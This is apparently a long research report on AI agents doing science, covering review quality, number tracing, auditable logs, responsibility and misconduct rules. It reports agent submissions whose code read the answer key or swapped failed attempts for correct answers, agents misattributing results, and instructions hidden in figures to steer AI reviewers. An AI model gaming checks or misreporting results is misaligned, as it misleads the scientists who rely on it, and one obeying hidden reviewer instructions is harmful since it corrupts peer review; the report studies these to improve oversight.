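Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 points higher for how well their claims fitted their evidence. The human papers scored slightly higher for novelty (by 0.39 points) and significance (by 0.30). Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans.

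According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. So the ratings are evidence for that laboratory's procedure more than for agents in general. The judges also read only the text, so they rated how rigorous each paper appeared.

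The difference in novelty was larger within a single subject, continual learning, which is about training models on new tasks without losing old skills. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, so they were not typical of what people write.

### How much does a warning tell the reader?

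In the final week, one of the laboratories founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. The referees read only the text. To test them, the journal gave them 16 drafts with a known flaw and the corrected version of each. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones.

Catching 11 of 16 flaws sounds useful until one asks how often a warning would be right. Suppose the journal receives 800 papers and 20% of them are flawed:

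| | Referees object | Referees do not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Sound papers | 400 | 240 | 640 |
| Total | 510 | 290 | 800 |

Only 110 of the 510 papers with a warning are flawed, or about 22%. An editor who knew nothing about a paper would already have put the chance at 20%. Papers without a warning are not much safer, since 50 of the 290 are flawed (17%). The general formula, for a share *b* of flawed papers, is

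P(flawed | warning) = *s* × *b* / [*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

where *s* is the share of flawed papers that get a warning (11/16) and *f* is the share of sound papers that get one (10/16). A warning is informative only if *s* is much larger than *f*, and here the two are almost equal.

The calculation is rough because it rests on only 16 pairs of drafts, which may have been unusually hard to judge. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, so the referees could object to it. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The referees might raise fewer false alarms on sound papers with no such disclosure.

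The same formula applies to the audit by Luo and colleagues. If 20% of papers had a given pitfall, a warning based on the paper alone would be right 21% of the time. Adding the trace and code would raise that to about 39%, but most warnings would still be false.

In some fields, serious flaws may be much rarer than 20%. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) charts the results of an AI search for counterexamples in mathematics papers. The search found errors that undermined a central claim in 5.95% of 656 papers posted before August 2026, and in 1.46% of 137 posted in the following two months. If 6% of papers were flawed, about 7% of warnings from the journal's text-only referees would be correct.

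### Do people review better?

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in AI reviews of published research. Four language models reviewed 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, but the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. If a model objects to every article, its recommendations can't help an editor choose between them. When Hamroun added one serious flaw to each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

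Human reviewers also miss serious errors, so these rates don't prove that people would do better. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also mention two other comparisons, which had mixed results. Human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, but editors at a cardiology journal who didn't know which reviews were by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

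These findings are compatible, because a review can be thorough and helpful to an author even if several of the problems it lists don't exist. An author can ignore a mistaken comment, but a journal that automatically rejects papers based on such comments will reject good work.

### Testing a criticism by running it

The agents' journal got much more reliable answers by running code. According to Maier, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees were often right that there was a problem, but neither they nor the editor could tell which criticisms mattered until someone tested them.

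Reading the code helped too. When the referees were unavailable because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

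After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

Some systems rerun the study as part of every review. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

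### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The accompanying website listed 872. According to the post, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000, and most of the errors were still uncorrected.

Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers, objected to both the scale and the findings of the audit in *In defense of astrophysics*. The audit of 50,000 papers looked for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer check of 659 papers, 200 of them chosen because they were highly cited. That rate, about 1.3 major errors per paper, is high enough to raise doubts about what the system counted as a major error.

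Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the AI's claims about papers he knew. The first was about a 2015 paper that simulated how the share of heavy elements in galaxies changes over time. The AI objected that the simulations matched observations only if one mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He did not consider it an error, even though he had helped write a paper criticising the same claim. The AI's correction also relied heavily on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid because of its known uncertainties.

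The AI had treated an ordinary scientific disagreement as an error with one right answer, much as other agents treat a correlation as a mechanism. An expert could spot this quickly, but a reader who doesn't know the field might trust the AI's correction more than the paper.

A few examples can't show how many of the 872 claims are wrong, and some may well identify real errors. But finding out takes an expert's time, and at an hour per claim, checking them all would take one person more than five months of full-time work. Durrett complains that people have ended up correcting the AI's errors instead of the AI correcting theirs.

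In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed all five, including one in a proof from his own 2023 paper. Flagged mistakes are easier to confirm in mathematics because an expert can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid, whereas nobody can settle in the same way whether a simulation agrees with observations "well enough".

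### Tracing a number to its source

Ordinary software can perform some checks without a language model's judgment. In the writing system *ScientistCrew* (2026), for example, code determines whether a number can be recomputed and whether a quotation appears in the abstract it is attributed to, so an agent can't get a wrong answer accepted by arguing for it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program of this kind to find misattributed numbers. Searching an agent's files for each reported number is not enough, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that the right result did not support. Their program also checks whether the number belongs to the result that the paper describes:

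1. It extracts each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation that has at least two significant digits, along with the words around it. In a table, those are the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the same number. Text and code that the agent wrote don't count as evidence.
3. It scores how well the words around the number match the label of each value it finds.
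4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values slightly above and below the real one.
5. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score is

score = shared words / √(words in the paper's context × distinct words in both)

If the paper's context has six words, the file label has five and they share three, they have eight distinct words between them. The score is 3 / √(6 × 8) ≈ 0.43.

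One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 in a result file under a label with the same words and scored the match 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, and the program did not certify the result.

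The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If 0.8747 and 0.8751 had matched equally well, the label would have been too vague to identify the real result. The program certified 1.3% of a set of deliberately false values with the decoy test, and would have certified 18.9% without it.

People checked 85 of the certified numbers and could trace 78 of them (92%) to the right result. But the program certified only 23% of all the results in the papers. People could also trace most of the numbers it did not certify, 57% in one sample and 72% in another.

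In a paper with 100 results, the program would verify about 23. Of the other 77, between 44 and 55 would be traceable, so anyone who treated "not verified" as "false" would wrongly accuse the agent in most cases. The program misses traceable numbers for ordinary reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words don't apply to the one being checked. In a table of similar results, decoys can match as well as the true value. The labels in a log file may also be too vague.

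A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, made the opposite mistake and accepted too many numbers. Given the same evidence as the program, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones. The program accepted seven of those 53. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable, so the two work well together. However, a number that passes both checks can still come from a bad experiment.

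The program also examines far more numbers than an LLM judge does. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had only about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly. But the program certified 14% of the numbers in those papers, compared with 76% of those in GPT-6-Astra's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Claude reported its headline numbers correctly but was less careful with the rest, though they would need to label more of its numbers by hand to be sure.

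### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding more reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, three reviewers will all miss a given error 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, 30% still get through.

Copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. A model that makes a false assumption when writing a paper will probably accept it when reviewing one. An agent that answers PECAM1 from memory would have little reason to question the same answer in another agent's report. Telling the reviewer to be strict doesn't give it knowledge that the author lacked. A second copy can still catch random slips, such as a typing error in a script, because it is unlikely to make the same slip.

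Evidence from practice fits this explanation. About two-thirds of the agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents on the same model families shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises an account by a team that used agents in a protein design competition. The team found that a separate reviewer helped but could not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Neither report measures how strongly the errors were correlated.

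One remedy is to use models from different companies. MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that Torres also describes, picks reviewers from different model families where it can. Such reviewers can disagree, as the two judges did on 8 of 30 papers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' comparison. But a disagreement doesn't show which reviewer is right, and a weak reviewer from another company may find fewer mistakes than a strong one from the same company. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same published text, so they probably still share some blind spots.

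A reviewer that runs on a different model also can't catch problems in evidence it never sees. GPT-5.4 passed immigration analyses by Claude agents that reached opposing conclusions, without seeing the statistical models the agents had left out. Authors can also deliberately exploit a reviewer's weaknesses. According to Torres, Retraction Watch has documented instructions hidden in published figures that can steer AI reviewers.

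### Records that an auditor can follow

A trace can run to thousands of steps, and an auditor may not know where to look. Ding and colleagues propose starting from each way a study can go wrong and working out the minimum record that would expose it. To detect post-hoc selection, for instance, an auditor needs a list of every experiment, including those the paper doesn't mention.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sets such requirements in advance. At each stage, a "validation contract" specifies the code, comparisons and files the agent must produce. In the team's own audit, 3.6% to 16.7% of the system's claims had drifted from the evidence, depending on the task and type of claim. These rates were lower than those of three other systems in all nine comparisons.

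The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, records how an agent's beliefs change. The agent registers each hypothesis with a testable prediction, a starting probability and a reason for that probability. After a test, it attaches the result as evidence and states a new probability. The software accepts the change only if the agent certifies that the test was adequate and its result valid. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or more, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or less.

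The software adds every change to a log and never deletes or overwrites an entry. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone altered an old entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

An auditor can therefore see which test changed the agent's confidence in an explanation. In one study of how metals arrange themselves in crystals, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered the probability to 0.14 after testing the explanation. It proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58 and refuted that too. In an ordinary trace, an auditor would have to piece this history together from scattered remarks.

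The log is useful only if the agent fills it in completely and accurately. In one run, an agent using the old model GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached any results. The agent also estimates the probabilities and certifies the evidence itself, so if it misreads a measurement, the log will contain both the misreading and the unjustified change in belief. The protocol's developers suggest having a separate agent or, where possible, ordinary software check the evidence instead.

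## Who answers for a finding that nobody closely supervised?

A log can show which step of a study went wrong, but not who should have prevented it. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually said that people are responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing or could have found out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. A driver whose brakes fail after a month of ignoring the warning light has neither excuse.

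A scientist who hands a study to an agent gives up some control and knowledge, because the agent makes most of the choices and the scientist may see only the finished paper. Someone who read and approved The AI Scientist's diffusion paper would have an excuse for missing the upscaling error in the code if nobody could reasonably expect them to check the code, but not for missing the worse score that was presented in the paper as an improvement.

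### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. The manufacturer answers for a machine that departs from its specification, and the operator answers for misusing one that works.
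3. A machine that learns changes its own rules in use, often in a form that people can't read. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict everything it will do.
4. So for some of the harm, no person meets the usual conditions. Society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Today's agents fit the third step only loosely, because the model inside an agent usually doesn't change while the agent works. But users still can't predict an agent's answers well, since two runs on identical data can give different ones.

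Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap isn't inevitable. People decide how to build these machines, when to use them and who must answer for them, so if nobody is responsible, that results from their decisions. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argued that most such machines act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or change them, which makes those people the natural candidates for responsibility.

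These replies are convincing for a scientist who publishes an agent's paper without reading it. The scientist couldn't have predicted the particular error, but knew that agents make errors and had full control over whether to publish. They are less convincing for a scientist who checked the paper carefully and still missed something. Blaming that person seems unfair, as does blaming anyone else who took reasonable care.

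That gap in blame already exists in human research. A careful researcher can publish a false result through bad luck, and colleagues normally treat it as an honest mistake. The problem is more serious if nobody can explain the result or nobody will correct it. Daniel Tigard draws on a similar distinction in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility takes several forms, some of which survive when others fail. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish separate gaps, including one in blame and one in explaining decisions to the public, and expect each to need its own remedy.

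### Five candidates for one wrong result

In the drifting detector example, the drift led an agent to report that heating a reaction raises its yield, although temperature makes no difference. Suppose a scientist read the agent's paper, found it convincing and published it, and another group then spent six months trying to build on it.

| Candidate | What they could have known | What they could have done |
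|---|---|---|
| Scientist who set the task | The log lists the order of the runs and contains no controls | Remeasured the first and best samples back to back |
| Head of the laboratory | How many agent studies each scientist was approving | Limited the number, or required a second check |
| Institution | That its laboratories used agents, but probably nothing about this study | Paid for training, record-keeping and time to check |
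| Developer of the agent | That the agent often leaves out controls, if tests or users had shown this | Made controls the default, or warned users |
| Operator of the instruments | How fast the detector drifts between calibrations | Calibrated it more often, or added a reference sample to every series |

The scientist had the best chance to prevent this error, because the missing controls were visible in the log and two more measurements would have exposed the problem. But the scientist may not have known that this detector drifts, and the operator, who did know, may never have seen the agent's plan. In an older laboratory, one researcher at the bench might have chosen the order of the runs and also noticed the readings creeping up. When the agent took over that researcher's work, nobody was made responsible for connecting the drift to the order of the runs.

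Small changes to the story alter who is most at fault. If the operator had warned everyone about the drift, the scientist would have little excuse. If the developer had advertised automatic controls and a software update had silently removed them, the developer would bear most of the blame. If the head of the laboratory had expected each scientist to approve 30 studies a week, careful checking would have been impossible, and the fault would lie largely with that policy. The institution is furthest from the error, but it may be the only party that can pay for better checking in every laboratory.

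### Answering, correcting, blame and payment

It is easier to say who is responsible for the false temperature effect once four duties are separated:

- **Answering** means explaining how the result came about. The scientist put it before the public and should answer for it, even if the error was hard to spot. The scientist will need the operator's calibration records, and perhaps information from the developer.
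- **Correcting** means withdrawing the claim and warning people who rely on it. The scientist can correct the paper. Only the developer can fix the agent and alert other users whose studies may have the same flaw.
- **Blame** depends on what each person knew and could reasonably have done. Several people may share it, or nobody may deserve it.
- **Paying** means bearing the cost, such as the other group's lost six months. It need not follow blame. An employer often pays for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong.

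The first two duties can be assigned before a study starts, because they don't depend on who turns out to be at fault. A laboratory can name one person to answer questions about each agent-run study and another to keep its records. Naming them closes the more serious part of the accountability gap, even when nobody is at fault.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) use the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop to illustrate the difference between causing harm and being responsible for it. The child caused the damage but isn't morally responsible, because the child can't act on moral principles. The parent may be responsible, because the parent had a duty to supervise. Resnik and colleagues treat AI agents like the child, since agents can cause errors but people have the duty to prevent them.

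### Can an agent be an author?

In an October review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, Resnik and colleagues apply this reasoning to authorship. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work and consent to its publication. They argue that this requires understanding one's duties and having an inner motivation to fulfil them. They find too little evidence that current agents have the properties these capacities need, such as consciousness, self-awareness and emotions like guilt. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less, and that future systems might qualify.

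They also don't want anyone to call agents "scientists", because scientists belong to a community that relies on shared values and trust. They compare an agent to a car's fuel pump. A mechanic can say that a faulty pump was responsible for a loss of power, but nobody blames the pump, and the mechanic repairs or replaces it.

One objection is that some papers may have no eligible author. If an agent does nearly all the work and a person only reads the draft, the person hasn't contributed enough and the agent can't take responsibility. In their review, Resnik and colleagues answer that people must take a larger part from the beginning. Where that hasn't happened, they consider it less than ideal but still possible for someone to become eligible by auditing the data, reproducing an experiment or proposing another interpretation before publication.

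Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, raises a harder problem, which is that many human authors can't answer for their papers either. In a large medical trial, one author may understand the statistics, another the patients at a single hospital and a third the laboratory tests. Sometimes no author can vouch for the whole paper. Levy sees three ways out:

1. Journals drop responsibility as a condition. Agents that make a substantial intellectual contribution could then be authors.
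2. Journals apply the condition strictly. This excludes agents, but also many people who now count as authors.
3. Journals require each author to answer only for their own contribution. Most current human authors would still qualify, and agents would not.

Resnik and colleagues object to proposals to drop responsibility because somebody must answer when data can't be reproduced or an image looks fabricated. That is a good argument against Levy's first option, but it doesn't require every author to answer for everything. The third option, in which each person answers only for their own part, meets the same need and describes large collaborations more accurately. But when agents do much of the work, nobody answers for their part under this option unless someone explicitly takes it on.

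Resnik and colleagues assign accountability to the people who use the agent, and give them three duties. They should oversee the agent closely, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They should disclose what it did, including its name and version and whether it designed or carried out experiments. After publication, they should answer questions, share data and code, correct errors and respond to accusations. The review also suggests giving each agent a tracking number, like the serial number of a microscope, so that researchers can tell whether one system keeps making the same kind of error.

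The comparison with graduate students supports oversight better than it supports blame. The review acknowledges that people don't usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct. It treats agents differently because otherwise nobody would be responsible, which it calls "morally indefensible". The need for a responsible person is a strong reason to make the scientist answer for the agent's work and correct it, but it doesn't show that the scientist did something wrong. Blame needs a further reason, such as publishing the output without reviewing it, which the review's authors consider reckless.

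### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A similar question arises about credit when a result looks good. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a new life sciences laboratory and its first result. The company says Claude "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The same post says the laboratory aims for a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step".

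The system involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. Anthropic compared the pattern to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool. But *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) notes that the company's experts don't yet know what the new system does.

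Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the MIT Technology Review article, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The MIT Technology Review article treated narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying as legitimate scientific work, and as notable for a general-purpose chatbot, but not as a discovery.

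Another objection concerned whether the system was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work by his own team, which had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had studied the system for four years without publishing, and had used Claude regularly for three of them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish account of the New York Times interview, reports that Mestre wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his team's work. He raised the possibility that it had such help but could not prove it.

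Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. An agent can search the literature thoroughly and still report as new something that another laboratory has known about for years.

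The trace of the 21-hour run could show what the agents read and calculated, but not what the model had learned in training. Outsiders can't easily check that, because only the developer has the records. So even if scientists answer for everything else in a paper, questions about where an agent's idea came from have to go to the company that built the model.

Google DeepMind faced a similar question in 2024. The microbiologist José Penadés described an unsolved problem to its agent Co-Scientist, and within two days the agent's top suggestion was the explanation his team had spent most of a decade establishing but had not yet published. Penadés first suspected that someone had accessed his computer, and wrote to Google to ask. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which tells the story, says the company confirmed it had not accessed his computer. Here too, the scientist had to rely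 on the developer's word.

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue for crediting AI systems with discoveries. Many philosophers hold that a discoverer must be competent in the field, know the limits of that competence, or have broad knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman offer Jocelyn Bell Burnell as a counterexample. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a regular signal in the records of a new radio telescope. She couldn't explain it and called it "scruff", but almost everyone agrees that she discovered the first pulsar.

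Duede and Friedman conclude that to discover something is to reveal or bridge a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap when she noticed a signal that nobody could explain. Someone who solves a well-defined problem that had resisted earlier attempts bridges one. Neither requires the discoverer to have a human scientist's understanding.

On this view, it doesn't count against Claude that nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Harrington's standard would be too strict, because it would also reduce Bell Burnell's first observation to the easy part. But she kept collecting data and took the signal to her supervisor, and the work that followed identified a new kind of star. The enzyme pattern hasn't reached that stage, so it is too early to compare its importance with CRISPR's. Mestre's four years of work are a stronger objection, because an agent can't reveal a gap that other people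 had already found.

An agent can be credited with a finding without being an author. Duede and Friedman say their view doesn't make AI systems scientists or candidates for prizes. A paper could therefore state that an agent found a pattern and name the people who answer for the claim. This arrangement becomes unfair if a company takes credit for its agent's successes and leaves users to answer for the failures. Anthropic can't do that here. It built the agent, directed the project and employs the laboratory's scientists, so it has to answer for the claim whoever gets the credit.

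### How much can a supervisor check?

A duty of oversight is fair only if people can carry it out. Suppose that 5% of the claims in an agent's work are wrong, and a reviewer picks claims at random and checks each one perfectly. The chance that *n* checks turn up at least one error is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

If 5% of the claims are wrong, a reviewer needs to check *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 claims, to have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. If only 1% are wrong, the number rises to 299. Reviewers also miss errors, as the expert who checked the AutoLabs procedures did. At the 5% error rate, a reviewer who recognises only 70% of the errors they see would need to check 85 claims instead of 59.

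The figure of 59 is for a very large pool of claims. In a paper with 200 claims, ten of them wrong, 51 checks are enough, but they would find only two or three of the ten errors on average. If a reviewer checks 59 claims from a large pool and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 5%, but the pool could still contain several mistakes.

At ten minutes per claim, 59 checks take almost ten hours. In the experiment with 936 agents, each laboratory averaged a little over two studies a week. Checking them this way would take each laboratory about 22 hours a week, which is possible but more than half of one person's job. If a laboratory produced 20 such studies a week, it would need five people who did nothing else.

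Resnik and colleagues anticipate the complaint that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an agent. They answer that rigour and accountability shouldn't be sacrificed for speed, and that close oversight makes sense while the technology is so new. If that is right, the number of studies a laboratory runs should depend on how many its staff can check, however fast and cheap the agents are. That decision belongs to the head of the laboratory more than to the scientist who signs each paper.

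A supervisor's time is also better spent on targeted checks than on random ones. A wrong chip name and a wrong main result count equally in the calculation, but only the wrong result changes the conclusion. A supervisor can start with the few numbers the conclusion depends on, trace them to their runs and repeat the most important experiment. Random checks are still useful for estimating how often the agent is wrong elsewhere.

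### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

The research institute Ai2, which builds AI models and agents for science, asked 17 natural, applied and social scientists what they would need before trusting agents with their own studies. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, groups their answers under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many of the scientists welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administrative work. Several said they check AI-generated answers against the original publications, because they worry about subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

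They also wanted to know things a correct answer doesn't reveal, such as which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. An agent that reads confidential patient data without permission has done something wrong even if its analysis is perfect. The calculation of 59 claims covers none of this, because a reviewer who checks only a paper's claims won't find a missing source or an unauthorised file.

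Some of the scientists were excited about faster progress, while others worried about whether human scientists would still have a role. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills to pass on to future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the person who produced it learned nothing. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate training may need periods without agents so that young scientists develop the judgment to use them well.

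Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of concern scientists have, but not how common each one is. Ai2 recruited the participants through a network from its earlier surveys, so they may have thought more about AI than most scientists. Ai2 proposes turning their concerns into tests, such as tests of whether an agent overlooks contradictory papers or opens files outside its permitted scope, but it has not yet developed them.

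### When checking means doing the experiment

A supervisor can compare a paper with its logs in hours, but testing whether a new biological idea is true can take months. *Conjecture Machines*, which Google DeepMind based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, calls this slow testing the main bottleneck. Agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, but cells still need time to grow and reactions to finish. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) had warned in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a flood of hypotheses could hold science back without reliable ways to test them at the same scale.

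Testing can also show that an agent chose better than a person. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to rank the agent against the expert, but nobody would have known which suggestions to trust without the experiment.

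Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, says that "a single hallucinated claim on page 10" can invalidate an entire output, and that finding it may take a scientist with deep expertise. Natarajan wants agents to recognise and report when they don't know something, as the protein-structure program AlphaFold does by giving a confidence level for each part of a prediction. Nobody has yet worked out how to make such confidence levels reliable for open-ended research.

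Google DeepMind recommends more public money for experimental facilities and automated laboratories. The company would benefit from this, since it develops agents whose ideas need testing, but the shortage it describes is real. Automated laboratories will relieve only part of it, because they are expensive, suit only some fields and can introduce errors.

Scientists can publish an agent's idea as an untested hypothesis until their laboratory can test it. They would then have to answer for how the agent arrived at the idea and for describing the evidence accurately. They would have to answer for whether the idea is true only if they published it as a finding.

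## How do misconduct rules, journals and the law treat an agent's error?

Misconduct rules apply to people, so an agent can't break them. When an agent's error reaches a published paper, an investigating committee has to decide what the scientist knew and did. Journals consider whether the paper is right and whether its authors disclosed how they produced it, while courts look mainly at the resulting harm. A journal may therefore retract a paper even if its author committed no misconduct and owes no damages.

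### The American definition

The main US rule on research misconduct is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers research supported by the Public Health Service, including through grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at any stage from the grant proposal to the published results, and excludes honest errors and differences of opinion. Fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification includes changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The government revised the rule in 2024 but kept the substance of both definitions.

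The current text, in the government's online eCFR, sets three conditions for a finding of misconduct. The conduct must depart significantly from what the research community accepts. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that misconduct more likely than not occurred.

When an error is unintended, the argument will usually be about whether the researcher was reckless, a term the rule did not define until 2024. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees these cases. Its *State of Mind* (2026) defines a reckless researcher as one who knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and was indifferent to it. Carelessness is therefore not misconduct if the researcher did not know of the risk in the particular circumstances.

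ORI's August 2026 guidance on generative AI applies the existing standard and creates no new offence. The National Science Foundation changed its own definition, which now includes misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", as NIH (2026) points out. A scientist with a grant from the foundation can't escape a misconduct finding just because an agent carried out the misconduct.

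### One wrong number and three scientists

Suppose an NIH-funded scientist asks an agent to test a new method for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The best existing method is right on 87% of the test images, and the new one on 84%. But the agent's paper gives the new method's accuracy as 91%, its score from a different run on easier images. The scientist publishes the paper. Agents often misattribute numbers this way.

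Since 91% is a real score, the error looks more like falsification than fabrication. Whether it is misconduct depends on the scientist.

If the scientist checked nothing, one could argue that they were reckless. Most people who use agents know that agents make mistakes, but a committee would have to decide whether this general knowledge is enough, and ORI's guidance doesn't settle the point. The case for recklessness would be stronger if the scientist had already corrected the same kind of mistake in the agent's previous paper. The scientist could also argue that they knew only of a risk of error, not of falsification. NIH seems unlikely to accept that argument, because its list of situations it may consider includes papers generated entirely with AI tools, "including agents", that may contain incorrect or misleading information.

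Now suppose the scientist traced 20 of the paper's 100 numbers to their runs and found no errors. A random sample of that size has only a 20% chance of including the one wrong number, but checking one shows some concern for accuracy. In *Honest Error* (2025), the Office of Research Integrity tells institutions to consider whether a researcher took reasonable steps to get the work right. The check would look less reasonable if the scientist left out the one number the conclusion depends on, though the omission may reflect poor judgment rather than indifference.

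Recklessness is easiest to argue if an automatic check warned the scientist that the 91% didn't match its run and they submitted the paper anyway, because they then knew of a specific risk. They could still defend themselves if the check also flagged most correct numbers, since ignoring a warning that is usually false shows less indifference. If the scientist opened the log, saw 84% and left 91% in the paper, they acted knowingly, and a committee can't also call that act reckless.

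Committees often have to infer a person's intent from a pattern, and ORI treats a set of falsifications that all support one hypothesis as a sign of intent. That inference is weaker when an agent chose the numbers, because the model may be biased towards good results even if the scientist did nothing to encourage it.

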